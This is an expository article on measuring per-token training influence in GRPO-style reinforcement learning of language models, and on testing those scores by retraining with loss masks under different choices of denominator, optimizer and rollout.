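# Testing per-token training influence in reinforcement learning by retraining with tokens masked

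## Rollouts, policy gradients and per-token influence scores

Training-data attribution is the study of which training data made a machine-learning model behave as it does. An attribution method scores each piece of data by estimating how much training on it raised or lowered some measured output of the model. Most attribution work concerns supervised learning, which uses a dataset fixed before training starts. Large language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward function grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make highly graded responses more likely. The training data are then the model's own outputs, and the smallest unit a method can score is the token, the word or word fragment that the model produces at each step.

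A token's influence score estimates how training on that token affects the model. The direct way to check the estimate is to repeat the training without that token's contribution and compare the two resulting models. A token mask makes this possible by setting the chosen tokens' terms in the training loss to zero while leaving the tokens in the text the model reads. Understanding what this comparison could confirm requires knowing how a training step uses a token and how the score is derived from that step.

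### One step of GRPO

A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ to each possible next token $o_t$, given the prompt $q$ and the tokens $o_{<t}$ it has already generated. It generates a response by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. A rollout is a complete response that the model samples during training and that receives a reward. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

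Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns rewards into a training signal by comparing rollouts within a group. The model samples $G$ rollouts to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, the critic, that learns to predict the reward. GRPO does without one. The advantage of rollout $i$, in the form that *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) uses, is

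$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, derived the general pattern: the effect of training on a prompt scales with $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of correct rollouts, and this factor peaks when half of them are correct.

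The optimizer then needs a gradient for each token. Let $p_{i,t}(\theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$ after reading the prompt and the rollout's earlier tokens. The token's gradient is

$$g_{i,t} = \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}(\theta),$$

which is the direction in parameter space along which the log-probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ rises fastest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, write one training step as

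$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i \sum_t A_i \, g_{i,t},$$

with step size $\eta$ and $N$ the number of tokens in the batch. The advantage acts as a multiplier on each token's gradient, as *DRACO* (2026) explains: a positive one pushes the token's probability up, a negative one pushes it down, and zero leaves it alone. All tokens of a rollout share the same multiplier. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and draws the consequence that when one correct step in the middle makes a rollout succeed, GRPO gives the preamble and the filler the same credit as that step.

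Real implementations often take several updates from one set of rollouts, so the model drifts from the version that sampled them. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips that ratio, which removes the gradient of a token whose probability has already moved far enough. Cheng and colleagues fold both operations into $A_i$, since they only rescale or cancel a token's gradient. Many implementations also add a penalty for straying from a reference model, and the sum above leaves out the gradient of that penalty.

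Normalization also varies. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* uses an objective that averages over the tokens in each rollout, then over rollouts, so a token in a short rollout gets more weight than a token in a long one. Dividing by $N$ instead weights all tokens equally. Anyone computing scores for a particular run has to use that run's normalization factor.

### The token influence score

Let $f(\theta)$ be the target, the measured model output to be explained. The simplest target is the log-probability of a particular response. The rate of a behavior, such as how often the model refuses a request, is also a sensible target, but it is measured by counting samples and its gradient is noisy to estimate, so researchers tend to use a smoother proxy. For performance, *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average log-probability of the actions that a reference policy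 took, weighted by their advantages.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion predicts how much it changes the target:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx \langle \nabla f(\theta),\, \theta' - \theta \rangle = \sum_i \sum_t \frac{\eta}{N} A_i \langle \nabla f(\theta),\, g_{i,t} \rangle.$$

Every term on the right belongs to one token, and that term is the token influence score:

$$s_{i,t} = \frac{\eta}{N}\, A_i\, \langle \nabla f(\theta),\, g_{i,t} \rangle.$$

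Cheng and colleagues carry out the expansion for the case where $f$ is the log-probability of one token in the batch, to study how tokens influence one another. We can adapt their result to an arbitrary target by replacing that token's gradient with $\nabla f$.

A positive score means that, to first order, training on the token raised $f$. Tokens from failed rollouts can also have positive scores. Their advantage is negative, so the update makes them less likely, which raises $f$ if making them more likely would have lowered it. The advantage is constant within a rollout, so scores in the same rollout differ only because of the inner product between each token's gradient and the gradient of $f$.

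The scores also add up. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of the rollout is $\sum_t g_{i,t}$, and because an inner product distributes over sums,

$$S_i = \frac{\eta}{N} A_i \Big\langle \nabla f(\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q) \Big\rangle = \sum_t s_{i,t}.$$

The rollout's score $S_i$ exactly equals the sum of its token scores. The only approximation is the Taylor expansion, which relates the total of all scores to the actual change in the target. Because the predicted effect of any set of tokens is the sum of their scores, a researcher who has computed the scores once can predict the effect of every possible mask. A rollout-level score can also hide token scores that offset each other. For example, a rollout whose tokens score +0.04, +0.02, −0.05 and 0 has a total score of only +0.01, although its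 third token pushed the target down five times as hard as the whole rollout pushed it up.

### From one step to a whole run

Training consists of many steps, and there are two standard ways to extend a one-step score. TracIn, a method from supervised learning, adds the one-step scores over all the steps in which a training example took part, or over a set of saved checkpoints if storing every step costs too much. For a token the sum is

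$$\sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{N_k}\, A_i\, \langle \nabla f(\theta_k),\, g_{i,t}(\theta_k) \rangle,$$

with $k$ running over the updates that used the rollout. In reinforcement learning this sum is usually short, because the model discards its rollouts after a few updates and samples new ones. Prompts come back more often, and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) restates TracIn at that level, as the inner product of the performance gradients of a training prompt and a test prompt.

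TracIn scores a token by the effect of its gradient at the moment of the update. It does not account for how later training steps alter the small parameter change that the gradient produced. Those steps can shrink the change, if other data pull the parameters back, or amplify it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction for plain gradient descent, which multiplies the change by $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ for each later step. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the current parameters.

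Influence functions, the older approach, consider only the end of training, not the path to it. They assume that training has converged to a minimum of a fixed loss, and they estimate how far that minimum would shift if one example counted slightly less. The estimate weights the gradient by the inverse of the curvature, so up to a constant the token's score is $A_i \, \nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_{i,t}$. The gradient counts for less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters that way quickly raises the loss on the other data, and it counts for more in flat directions. The score is still linear in $g_{i,t}$, so token scores still sum to the rollout's score. However, Deng and colleagues note that the assumptions of strong convexity and convergence rarely hold in modern deep learning. In reinforcement learning the loss also isn't fixed, because each round trains on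 responses from the latest model.

### Estimators built for reinforcement learning

Several groups have adapted these ideas to reinforcement learning, mostly to choose which data to discard. For language models, the estimators below score whole responses or training examples rather than single tokens.

The local framework of Hu and colleagues treats each round of PPO separately. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so TracIn applies directly. Each score is for one action at one time step (a record) in control tasks, and for one complete response in language-model training. To test the scores, they deleted the records with negative scores, retrained from the start of the round and measured the return over three random seeds. Performance improved consistently. Filtering in every round reduced the number of rounds needed to match standard training by 20 to 67% across the control environments.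 The retraining test shows that the records with negative scores did harm as a group, but does not establish whether the size or ranking of individual scores was right. Deleting every negative record was often worse than deleting some of them, which Hu and colleagues attribute to influences that do not simply add up. They also say that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

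Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed RFT-Inf in *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*. They define the influence of a training example as the effect that removing it would have on the final training reward, and approximate this by the alignment between the example's gradient and the average gradient of all examples. As evidence, they report higher reward and faster convergence. A follow-up by Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, defines the same quantity for a single update and proves a bound on the estimation error. Both the bound and the score are proportional to the step size, so smaller steps do not make the guaranteed error small relative to the score. The empirical support is again improved performance, with benchmark gains of roughly 1 to 6%.

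*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) introduces influence-guided PPO, which scores a response by the inner product of its gradient with a validation gradient computed from worked solutions that people preferred. The method drops responses with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores. Shu and colleagues tested it on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with five runs of each trained model, and compared it with ordinary PPO and with random filtering, which did worse. They also had GPT-4o label responses that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and these were more common among the responses with negative scores. This is evidence that the scores track something about quality, but it doesn't measure how any response changed the model.

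In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same score with PPO, GRPO and a third algorithm. They judged it by test reward and by how many training steps it saved, which was about a fifth on average. A filter can produce such gains even if its scores get only the sign right, and only on average. Identifying which tokens caused a behavior requires more accurate scores.

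### Three questions about tokens

Researchers use similar mathematics, and often the same vocabulary, for three different questions. The first, which is the subject here, is which training token changed the model. The second is credit assignment, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) defines as the question of which actions are causally responsible for the observed return. The third, input attribution, is which words of the prompt produced a particular answer from a finished model.

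An example from *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) illustrates the difference between credit, training influence and input attribution. A rollout contains the filler phrase "Let me think" and the calculation "23+45=68", and it receives the reward. The phrase probably contributed nothing to the reward, so its credit is close to zero. Yet GRPO multiplied its gradient by the same advantage as the calculation's, so its influence on how often the trained model produces "Let me think" may be considerable. Input attribution would measure how much the numbers in the question affected the answer, with the model's parameters fixed.

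Khandoga and colleagues estimate credit by replacing a span of reasoning with placeholder tokens and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The technique descends from occlusion, an input attribution method in which researchers cover parts of an image and see how the prediction changes. They call this masking, but it hides text from the model, whereas a token mask here leaves the text in place and removes only the gradient. The method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks even more like an influence score. It weights each token by the alignment between a reward model's gradient and the direction of the GRPO update. However, they use these weights to decide how much each token should count in training, while an influence score estimates the effect a token had at the weight it was actually given.

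### Why a score needs testing

A token influence score is a local linear estimate of how a training run would have differed if the token had contributed no gradient, computed using only gradients from the actual run. Deng and colleagues measured the error of such estimates in supervised training by removing single examples from single updates and retraining. Much of the error came from the optimizer. The formulas above assume plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update using a running average of squared gradients. Under AdamW, a token also affects how every other token's contribution is scaled, so the step is no longer an exact sum of separate token terms.

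For a Llama model with one billion parameters, scores that assumed plain gradient descent had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the true effects. Scores that assumed AdamW reached 0.28 at the highest learning rate and 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error came mainly from the linear approximation and grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because changing the model changes the rollouts it generates. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the influence of records across several rounds of PPO. In a simulated moon-landing task, it found some records that looked harmful over a short horizon but proved beneficial over a longer one.

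The run that did not happen also has more than one possible outcome. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and in reinforcement learning it affects, among other things, which tokens the model samples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore produce different models. In experiments by Khandoga and colleagues, weighting tokens by credit raised one model's accuracy from 83.4% to 84.3%, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.5 to 0.6 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation, because parallel hardware can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next.

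The effect of a single token is likely to be far smaller than a point of accuracy. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with single records, whose deletion often had an effect too small to distinguish from the randomness of retraining. They instead deleted 4,096 records at a time, in 100 random subsets, and retrained 32 times for each subset. On two simulated robots, the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects was 0.19 and 0.22 for their estimator, which accounts for later updates, and 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Perfect scores would give a correlation of 1 only if retraining had no noise, so the noise left in the measured effects may explain part of the shortfall.

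## What it means to remove a token from training

Masked retraining compares a run with "the same run without this token", which can describe several different experiments. The researcher must decide whether the token stays in the text, whether it still counts toward the batch's token total, whether the other tokens keep their advantages, how many updates the mask covers, and whether the changed model trains on the old rollouts or samples new ones. Each decision can change the masking effect, which is the target's value after normal training minus its value after masked training.

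A token influence score predicts the result of only one of these experiments. The score is the token's own term in a plain gradient step, so it predicts what happens when that term is set to zero and the rest of the sum doesn't change. This experiment keeps the text, the denominator $N$, the advantages and the rollouts the same, and masks the token in exactly the updates used to compute the score. Another experiment may be more interesting, but its results may disagree with the scores because the scores estimate something else.

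### A batch of four tokens

A small constructed example shows the differences. Tokens a and b come from a successful rollout with advantage +1, and tokens c and d come from a failed one with advantage −1. The batch has $N = 4$ tokens, and the step size is 0.4. The target is linear with gradient (1, 0), so only the first parameter matters and the first-order scores are exact. Each score is 0.1 times the advantage times the first component of the token's gradient.

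| Token | $A$ | $g$ | Score | Effect, $N$ kept at 4 | Effect, divided by 3 | Effect, sign-only step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.8 |
| b | +1 | (0.4, −1) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.8 |
| c | −1 | (0.6, 0.5) | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.087 | 0 |
| d | −1 | (0.1, 0) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.020 | 0 |

Together, the four tokens raise the target by 0.02 in a plain gradient step. The last three columns show the effect of masking one token under three versions of the update, and only the first of these columns matches the scores.

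### The loss term or the text

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that every token plays in training. A token is a target when training teaches the model to produce it, and it is context when the model reads it to predict later tokens. Masking a token removes only its role as a target. Suppose a rollout contains the word "Wait", followed by the correction of an error, and earns the reward. Masking "Wait" removes the push toward writing that word, but the update still makes the correction more likely after "Wait", because the model still reads the masked word when predicting every later token.

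A token's role as context for later tokens can matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 9 billion tokens after replacing about a tenth of them, and used the replacements as prediction targets only, as context only, or as both. Replacements chosen by a small language model to fit the preceding text did less damage than random tokens when used as targets, but more when used as context. Masking the loss at exactly the replaced positions did not reduce the damage from these plausible replacements, but adding a flag to the input that marked the same positions as unreliable reduced it by about 40%. This was pretraining on corrupted text, so the numbers don't carry over to reinforcement learning. But a model's rollout tokens are also chosen to fit the preceding text, and masking a token can have almost no effect even when that token strongly affected what the model learned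 from the tokens after it.

The alternative to loss masking is to take the token out of the text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes unwanted knowledge from pretraining data, compares loss masking to replacing each unwanted token with a placeholder. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model still reads the unwanted tokens and may form useful representations of them. The placeholder prevents this but breaks up the context. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which keeps private data out of fine-tuned models, adds three options: blocking attention to the chosen tokens, shrinking their gradients, or discarding every example that contains one. Discarding examples left only 293 records in its experiment.

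Deleting a token causes an extra problem in reinforcement learning. The model sampled the later tokens with the deleted one in context, and the grader scored the complete response. Without the token, the remaining text is no longer a rollout the model produced, every later token has a different probability, and the reward is for a different response. The end of a rollout is an exception because no remaining token depends on it. Deleting it gives the same gradient as masking it, provided the reward and the denominator stay fixed.

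Masking the loss is the right choice for testing influence scores because it changes only that token's term in the summed loss. Deleting the token or blocking attention to it is suited to finding out what the model learned from reading it. Penalizing the token is a stronger intervention than any of these, and it measures the effect of training the model to make the token less likely.

### The denominator

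If the update still divides by 4 after masking c, the target rises by 0.08 instead of 0.02, and the masking effect is −0.06, which equals c's score. If the update divides by 3, the number of remaining tokens, each of them counts for a third more, so the target rises by about 0.107 and the masking effect is about −0.087.

The general relation follows from a line of algebra. Let a mask cover $m$ of the $N$ tokens, let $S_M$ be the sum of their scores, and let $S$ be the sum over the whole batch. With the smaller denominator, the masking effect is

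$$\frac{N}{N-m}\left(S_M - \frac{m}{N}\,S\right).$$

Renormalizing thus measures how far the masked tokens' scores lie above or below the batch average. Even a token with a score of zero has an effect, because masking it enlarges the step from every other token. In a single update, masks of equal size keep their ranking because they share the same factor and offset, but masks of different sizes do not. If the objective averages within each rollout before averaging across rollouts, masks keep their ranking only if each removes the same fraction of every rollout.

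Renormalizing can be reasonable in long runs. A run that masks half of its tokens and keeps $N$ takes steps roughly half as long, so its model may differ from the original simply because it has learned less. Renormalizing restores the typical step length, but it also changes the weight of every unmasked token, which was supposed to stay the same. Keeping $N$ fixed is better for comparison with influence scores. *Surprise Masking* does the equivalent when it shrinks gradients, dividing by all the supervised tokens in the batch, including the selected ones. Code that averages the loss over unmasked tokens renormalizes automatically, so researchers need to check which version their training library implements.

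### The optimizer

Even with the right denominator, the scores assume that the step is proportional to the summed gradient. Adam's first update is far from proportional because its running averages contain only the current gradient. Adam in effect divides each parameter's gradient by its absolute value, so the parameter moves by the full step size in the direction set by the gradient's sign.

In the toy batch, the advantage-weighted gradients of tokens a, b, c and d for the first parameter are 0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and −0.1. They sum to +0.2, so a sign-only step raises the target by 0.4. Masking c changes the sum to +0.8, but the sign and the step stay the same, so c has no effect even though its score is the largest in absolute terms. Masking a changes the sum to −0.3, so the target falls by 0.4 instead of rising by 0.4, an effect of 0.8. Masking b also makes the sum negative and has the same effect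 as masking a, although b has a lower score.

Later Adam steps are smoother because the running averages also include earlier gradients. But masking a token changes those averages, which changes the size of later steps that don't involve the token. Deng and colleagues account for this by tracking how a change in the gradient affects both of Adam's running averages as well as the parameters. For GPT-2, this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true single-example effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. Clipping the gradient's norm also links the tokens, because removing one with a large gradient can mean that the others' gradients are scaled down less.

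Adam also makes the choice of denominator less important when the mask removes the same share of every batch, because multiplying every gradient in a run by the same constant hardly changes Adam's steps. If the share varies, the choice of denominator scales each batch's gradient by a different factor, and Adam does not cancel that out.

### Random masks with reweighting

Random masks allow another way to make up for the missing tokens. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, wanted to save computation by training on part of each rollout without changing the average update. They keep token $t$ of rollout $i$ with probability $p_{i,t}$ and divide the loss of each kept token by that probability, a correction known in statistics as Horvitz–Thompson estimation. For a rollout of $T_i$ tokens with losses $L_{i,t}$, the training loss becomes

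$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t w_{i,t}\, L_{i,t},$$

where the weight $w_{i,t}$ is $1/p_{i,t}$ for a kept token and 0 for a masked one. Since a token stays with probability $p_{i,t}$, its weight averages 1, and the expected gradient is the same as without a mask. The divisor remains the original length, and the rewards and advantages still come from the complete response. The argument requires every token to have some chance of staying.

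Random masking adds variance to the gradient. The average squared length of a token's gradient grows by a factor of $1/p$, and with independent masks each token adds to the variance of the sum $(1-p)/p$ times its squared contribution. If each token of the toy batch stays with probability one half, the plain gradient step still raises the target by 0.02 on average over the 16 possible masks, but the standard deviation of this change is 0.088, more than four times the average.

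The update step can also be biased even when the gradient is unbiased. With the sign-only update, the target rises by 0.4 on the full toy batch but by an average of only 0.025 across the 16 masks, because nearly half of the masks reverse the step's direction.

Sang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO five times per method. Keeping a random half of the tokens gave 76.8% accuracy on the MATH benchmark (95% confidence interval ±0.6 points), the same as full training (±0.3 points). Always dropping the second half of each response gave 63.3%. Reweighting cannot correct for this because the late tokens are never present. Keeping a random-length beginning of each response gave 76.4% and cut the time for forward and backward passes by 29%. Results on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied more. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, full training scored 25.9% and the random half 19.0%, with overlapping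 confidence intervals.

These results suggest that accuracy is an insensitive target for a test with random masks, because discarding half of the tokens may not change it measurably. The weights also change the effect of masking: when $p$ is one half, every kept token counts double, so masking one more token has twice the effect that its score predicts. Under plain gradient steps, a constant $p$ scales all effects equally, so their ranking does not change.

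### Advantages and penalties

Masking a token doesn't change the response or its reward, so there is normally no reason to recompute advantages. A researcher who removes a whole rollout, however, has to decide whether to recompute them. Suppose the researcher removes one of the two correct rollouts in a group of eight and recomputes the group's statistics. The other correct rollout's advantage rises from about +1.73 to +2.45, and those of the wrong rollouts move from about −0.58 to −0.41, so every remaining token in the group has a different weight. If both correct rollouts are removed, the recomputed advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

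Masking all the tokens of a rollout tests the sum of their scores if the advantages stay fixed. If the advantages are recomputed without the rollout, the experiment tests what would have happened if the model had never sampled that response, including how its absence changes the other responses' advantages. That effect is worth measuring, but the sum of the token scores doesn't capture it. The same problem occurs when masking individual tokens if the code standardizes advantages over a batch's unmasked tokens, because masking one token then changes the advantages of the others.

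Researchers must also decide whether masking a token should remove its share of the penalty for straying from a reference model. In the GRPO loss that Sang and colleagues write down, each token's term includes that share, so setting the whole term to zero removes it too. The basic influence score leaves the penalty out. To make the two consistent, a researcher can either mask only the reward-driven part of the loss or add the penalty's gradient to the score.

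### One update or every update

When GRPO uses a rollout in several updates, a token's score for one update predicts the effect of masking the token in that update alone. A TracIn sum over the updates predicts the effect of masking it in all of them.

Masking a token in only one update can miss its influence because of clipping. Suppose that, without a mask, the first update raises the token's probability to the clipping limit, so the token contributes no gradient to the second. If the token is masked in the first update only, its probability may still be below the limit at the second update, which then makes the increase that the mask prevented. The measured effect would be small even though the token influenced training. Measuring a token's total influence therefore requires masking it in every update that used its rollout.

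Masking a kind of token, such as every "Wait", requires a rule that applies throughout the run. A list of positions works only while the rollouts stay the same, because those tokens appear at different positions in new rollouts.

### Frozen or fresh rollouts

After the masked update, the model is slightly different and would sample different rollouts in the next round. The researcher can ignore this and keep training it on the original run's rollouts, or let it sample its own. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both versions precisely. Each piece of experience has a weight that scales its effect on learning, and a weight of zero means the learner observed the experience but did not learn from it. Everything up to that experience stays fixed, and afterwards the learner either replays the recorded data or collects new data.

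Rege proves that the influence with new data equals the average influence on replayed data plus a correction. The correction is the sum, over all possible futures, of the change in each future's probability times the target's value at the end of that future. Frozen retraining leaves this correction out.

The two versions can have opposite signs. In Rege's example, a learner chooses between two options, called arms. It has just received a reward for arm 1, which raised its probability of choosing that arm to one half, and one more round follows. Arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 nearly always does. The learner divides each reward by the probability of the choice it made, so a reward for a less likely choice causes a larger update.

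When the second round is frozen, a higher probability of arm 1 before that round nearly always leads to a lower one after it. If the recorded choice is arm 1, the second reward pushes less strongly toward it, and with a large step size this reduction outweighs the higher starting probability. If the recorded choice is arm 0, the push away from arm 1 is stronger. With fresh sampling, the first reward also makes the learner more likely to choose arm 1 again, which raises its probability to about 95%. When the second-round step size is 1.5 and arm 0 gives a reward 99% of the time, Rege's formulas give an influence of −0.02 with frozen data and +0.22 with fresh data.

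Such reversals need large steps. Rege also proves that if the learner's choices stay away from certainty, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, while the influence itself shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. That result applies to a run of fixed length, but lower learning rates usually go with longer runs, and every later round adds a term to the gap.

### How RL-IF separates the two effects

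RL-IF, the estimator of Liu and colleagues, is meant to account for later sampling without retraining. It estimates how much the target would change at the end of training if one sample were removed from a single minibatch, the divisor stayed at the minibatch size $b$, and the changed policy sampled all later rollouts.

Let $\Delta$ be the first-order change in the parameters that the removal causes. It starts as the sample's missing step, $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla \ell(z)$, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the removed sample $z$. Update $j$ of a later round $t$ then transforms it according to

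$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = U_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + V_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)},$$

with

$$U_t^{(j)} = I - \frac{\eta_t}{b} H_t^{(j)}, \qquad V_t^{(j)} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_x \nabla \ell(x)\, \nabla \log P_t(x)^\top.$$

The first term, the optimization effect, is the usual curvature correction for later gradient steps, where $H_t^{(j)}$ is the minibatch's summed Hessian. In the second term, the sampling effect, $P_t(x)$ is the probability of sampling $x$ in round $t$. The product $\nabla \log P_t(x)^\top \Delta_t^{(0)}$ estimates how much more likely the changed policy would have been to produce $x$, and the formula adjusts the gradient from $x$ in that proportion. The second term is zero in the round that contains the removed sample, because that round's sampling is already over. The influence score is the inner product of the final $\Delta$ with the target's gradient, and one backward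 pass through the recorded run computes the scores of all samples.

Liu and colleagues found that the sampling effect was often negligible. Their retraining test on the two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, used fresh rollouts over two rounds. Dropping the sampling term lowered the rank correlation from 0.192 to 0.191 on Ant and left it unchanged on HalfCheetah, so the term added almost nothing to these predictions. But correlations of about 0.2 leave much of the measured variation unexplained, and there could still be a sampling effect that the first-order formula misses.

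FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, gave a different result. They removed single samples and used 256 retraining runs, again with fresh sampling over two rounds. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 for the full estimator, 0.46 without the sampling term and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the full estimator's advantage is suggestive at best. The advantage is consistent with a diagnostic ratio they computed from the learning rate, the sensitivity of the sampling distribution and the curvature of the loss. This ratio was much larger in FrozenLake (about 0.009) than in HalfCheetah (0.00002) or Ant (0.0000005).

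They also derived a bound on how much the sampling effect can add over $H$ rounds, relative to the optimization effect. The bound is roughly $\alpha(1 + \log H)$ when $\alpha$ is small, where $\alpha$ grows with the size of the gradients, the sensitivity of the sampling distribution and the initial step size. The derivation assumes a learning rate that falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removal, so it does not cover a constant rate.

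In a separate test with frozen rollouts, RL-IF's agreement with retraining declined only slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn agreed well with retraining over one round but failed over longer horizons. A simple sum of one-step scores is therefore inadequate even when rollouts are frozen, because later updates still transform the original change.

Their experiment with a language model used the version without the sampling term. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to produce less toxic text and dropped the samples with the most harmful scores, up to a tenth of each two-round window. This reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as the standard procedure did. The gain is evidence that the scores work as a filter, but the experiment did not compare the scores with the effects of removing individual samples, so the size of the sampling effect in language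 models remains unknown.

### What frozen rollouts leave out

The sampling effect probably matters for some language model behaviors, because a reward can reinforce a behavior only after the model has sampled it. Suppose an early token raises the rate of a rare, rewarded behavior from 1% to 2%. With 1,000 rollouts per round, the original run has about 20 instances to reinforce in the next round, while a masked run that samples afresh has about 10. Frozen retraining trains the masked model on the original 20. The model therefore learns the behavior from rollouts it would not have produced, so the experiment understates the token's effect.

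In GRPO, training on frozen rollouts can also overstate a token's effect. Suppose training on a token made the original model so reliable on a problem that all eight rollouts in later groups were correct. Those rollouts have zero advantage, so the masked model learns nothing about the problem from them. If it sampled its own rollouts, it would still get some right and some wrong, receive nonzero advantages, and perhaps catch up with the original model.

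In principle, recorded data can sometimes supply the missing correction. When prompts and grading do not depend on the model, the model affects its future data only through the tokens it chooses. Rege shows that in this case, weighting each recorded future by its probability under the changed model divided by its probability under the original gives the same answer as fresh sampling. But the weight is a product over every later token, so over a long run a few futures would probably dominate the average, and a single training run records only one future.

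Reusing frozen rollouts saves sampling time, which makes up around 70% of typical GRPO runs, according to profiles that Sang and colleagues cite. Both runs also train on the same text, which avoids the extra noise of fresh sampling. But the masked model drifts away from the policies that produced the rollouts, so the data suit it less with every round. When Liu and colleagues retrained on filtered frozen rollouts, they added a penalty to limit this drift, and extending the window beyond about five rounds brought no further benefit.

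Frozen rollouts are the fair test for scores that contain no sampling term. Fresh rollouts are needed to claim how the finished model would have behaved without the token. Rege describes a compromise in which the changed learner influences the data for a limited number of rounds, after which the rollouts come from the original policies. Within a single round there is no choice to make, because the model samples all of the round's rollouts before the first update.

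## Masking tokens in a single update

Masked retraining takes the least compute when it lasts for one update. A researcher saves the model and a batch of graded rollouts, then takes one training step on the whole batch. The researcher then goes back to the saved model, repeats the step with some tokens masked, and compares the two updated models. Each mask requires one step instead of a whole run, so a researcher can try many masks.

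Cheng and colleagues used such updates to explain why a GRPO update that rewards a successful rollout often makes many of its tokens less likely. Their target is the log-probability of a single token in the batch.

### How the tokens in a batch affect one another

Number the batch's tokens from 1 to $N$, and let $A_k$ be the advantage of the rollout that contains token $k$. For one plain gradient step, the first-order expansion of token $j$'s log-probability is

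$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k \rangle\Big).$$

The first term is the token's effect on itself. It always has the sign of the token's own advantage, because a squared length is never negative. Every other term is the influence score of another token $k$ on the target $\log p_j$. Cheng and colleagues call these terms coupling, but to first order they just add. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar token-by-token decomposition of a GRPO update, leaving out clipping.

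A constructed example shows how the other terms can outweigh the first. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two correct ones have advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. Suppose the word "Since" occurs once in each, its gradient always has squared length 1, and any two of these gradients have an inner product of 0.8. In units of $\eta/N$, the log-probability of "Since" in one correct rollout rises by 1.73 from its own term and 1.39 from the other correct rollout, and falls by 2.77 from the six wrong ones. The net change is +0.35, a fifth of the change from its own term alone. If the other correct rollout doesn't contain the word, the net change is −1.04, so the update makes "Since" less likely in a correct rollout.

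### Token flipping

To see how often this happens in practice, Cheng and colleagues compared every token's log-probability before and after GRPO updates on three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They measured both with the training code, because the faster software that generates rollouts gives slightly different probabilities for the same model. They treated changes smaller than one millionth as no change. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage, which Cheng and colleagues call token flipping. Successful and failed rollouts had very similar shares of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were of similar size.

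Training on only the successful rollouts removed most of the flipping. The expansion accounts for this. Without the failed rollouts, every advantage is positive, and the large inner products between tokens are mostly positive too, so nearly every contribution is upward.

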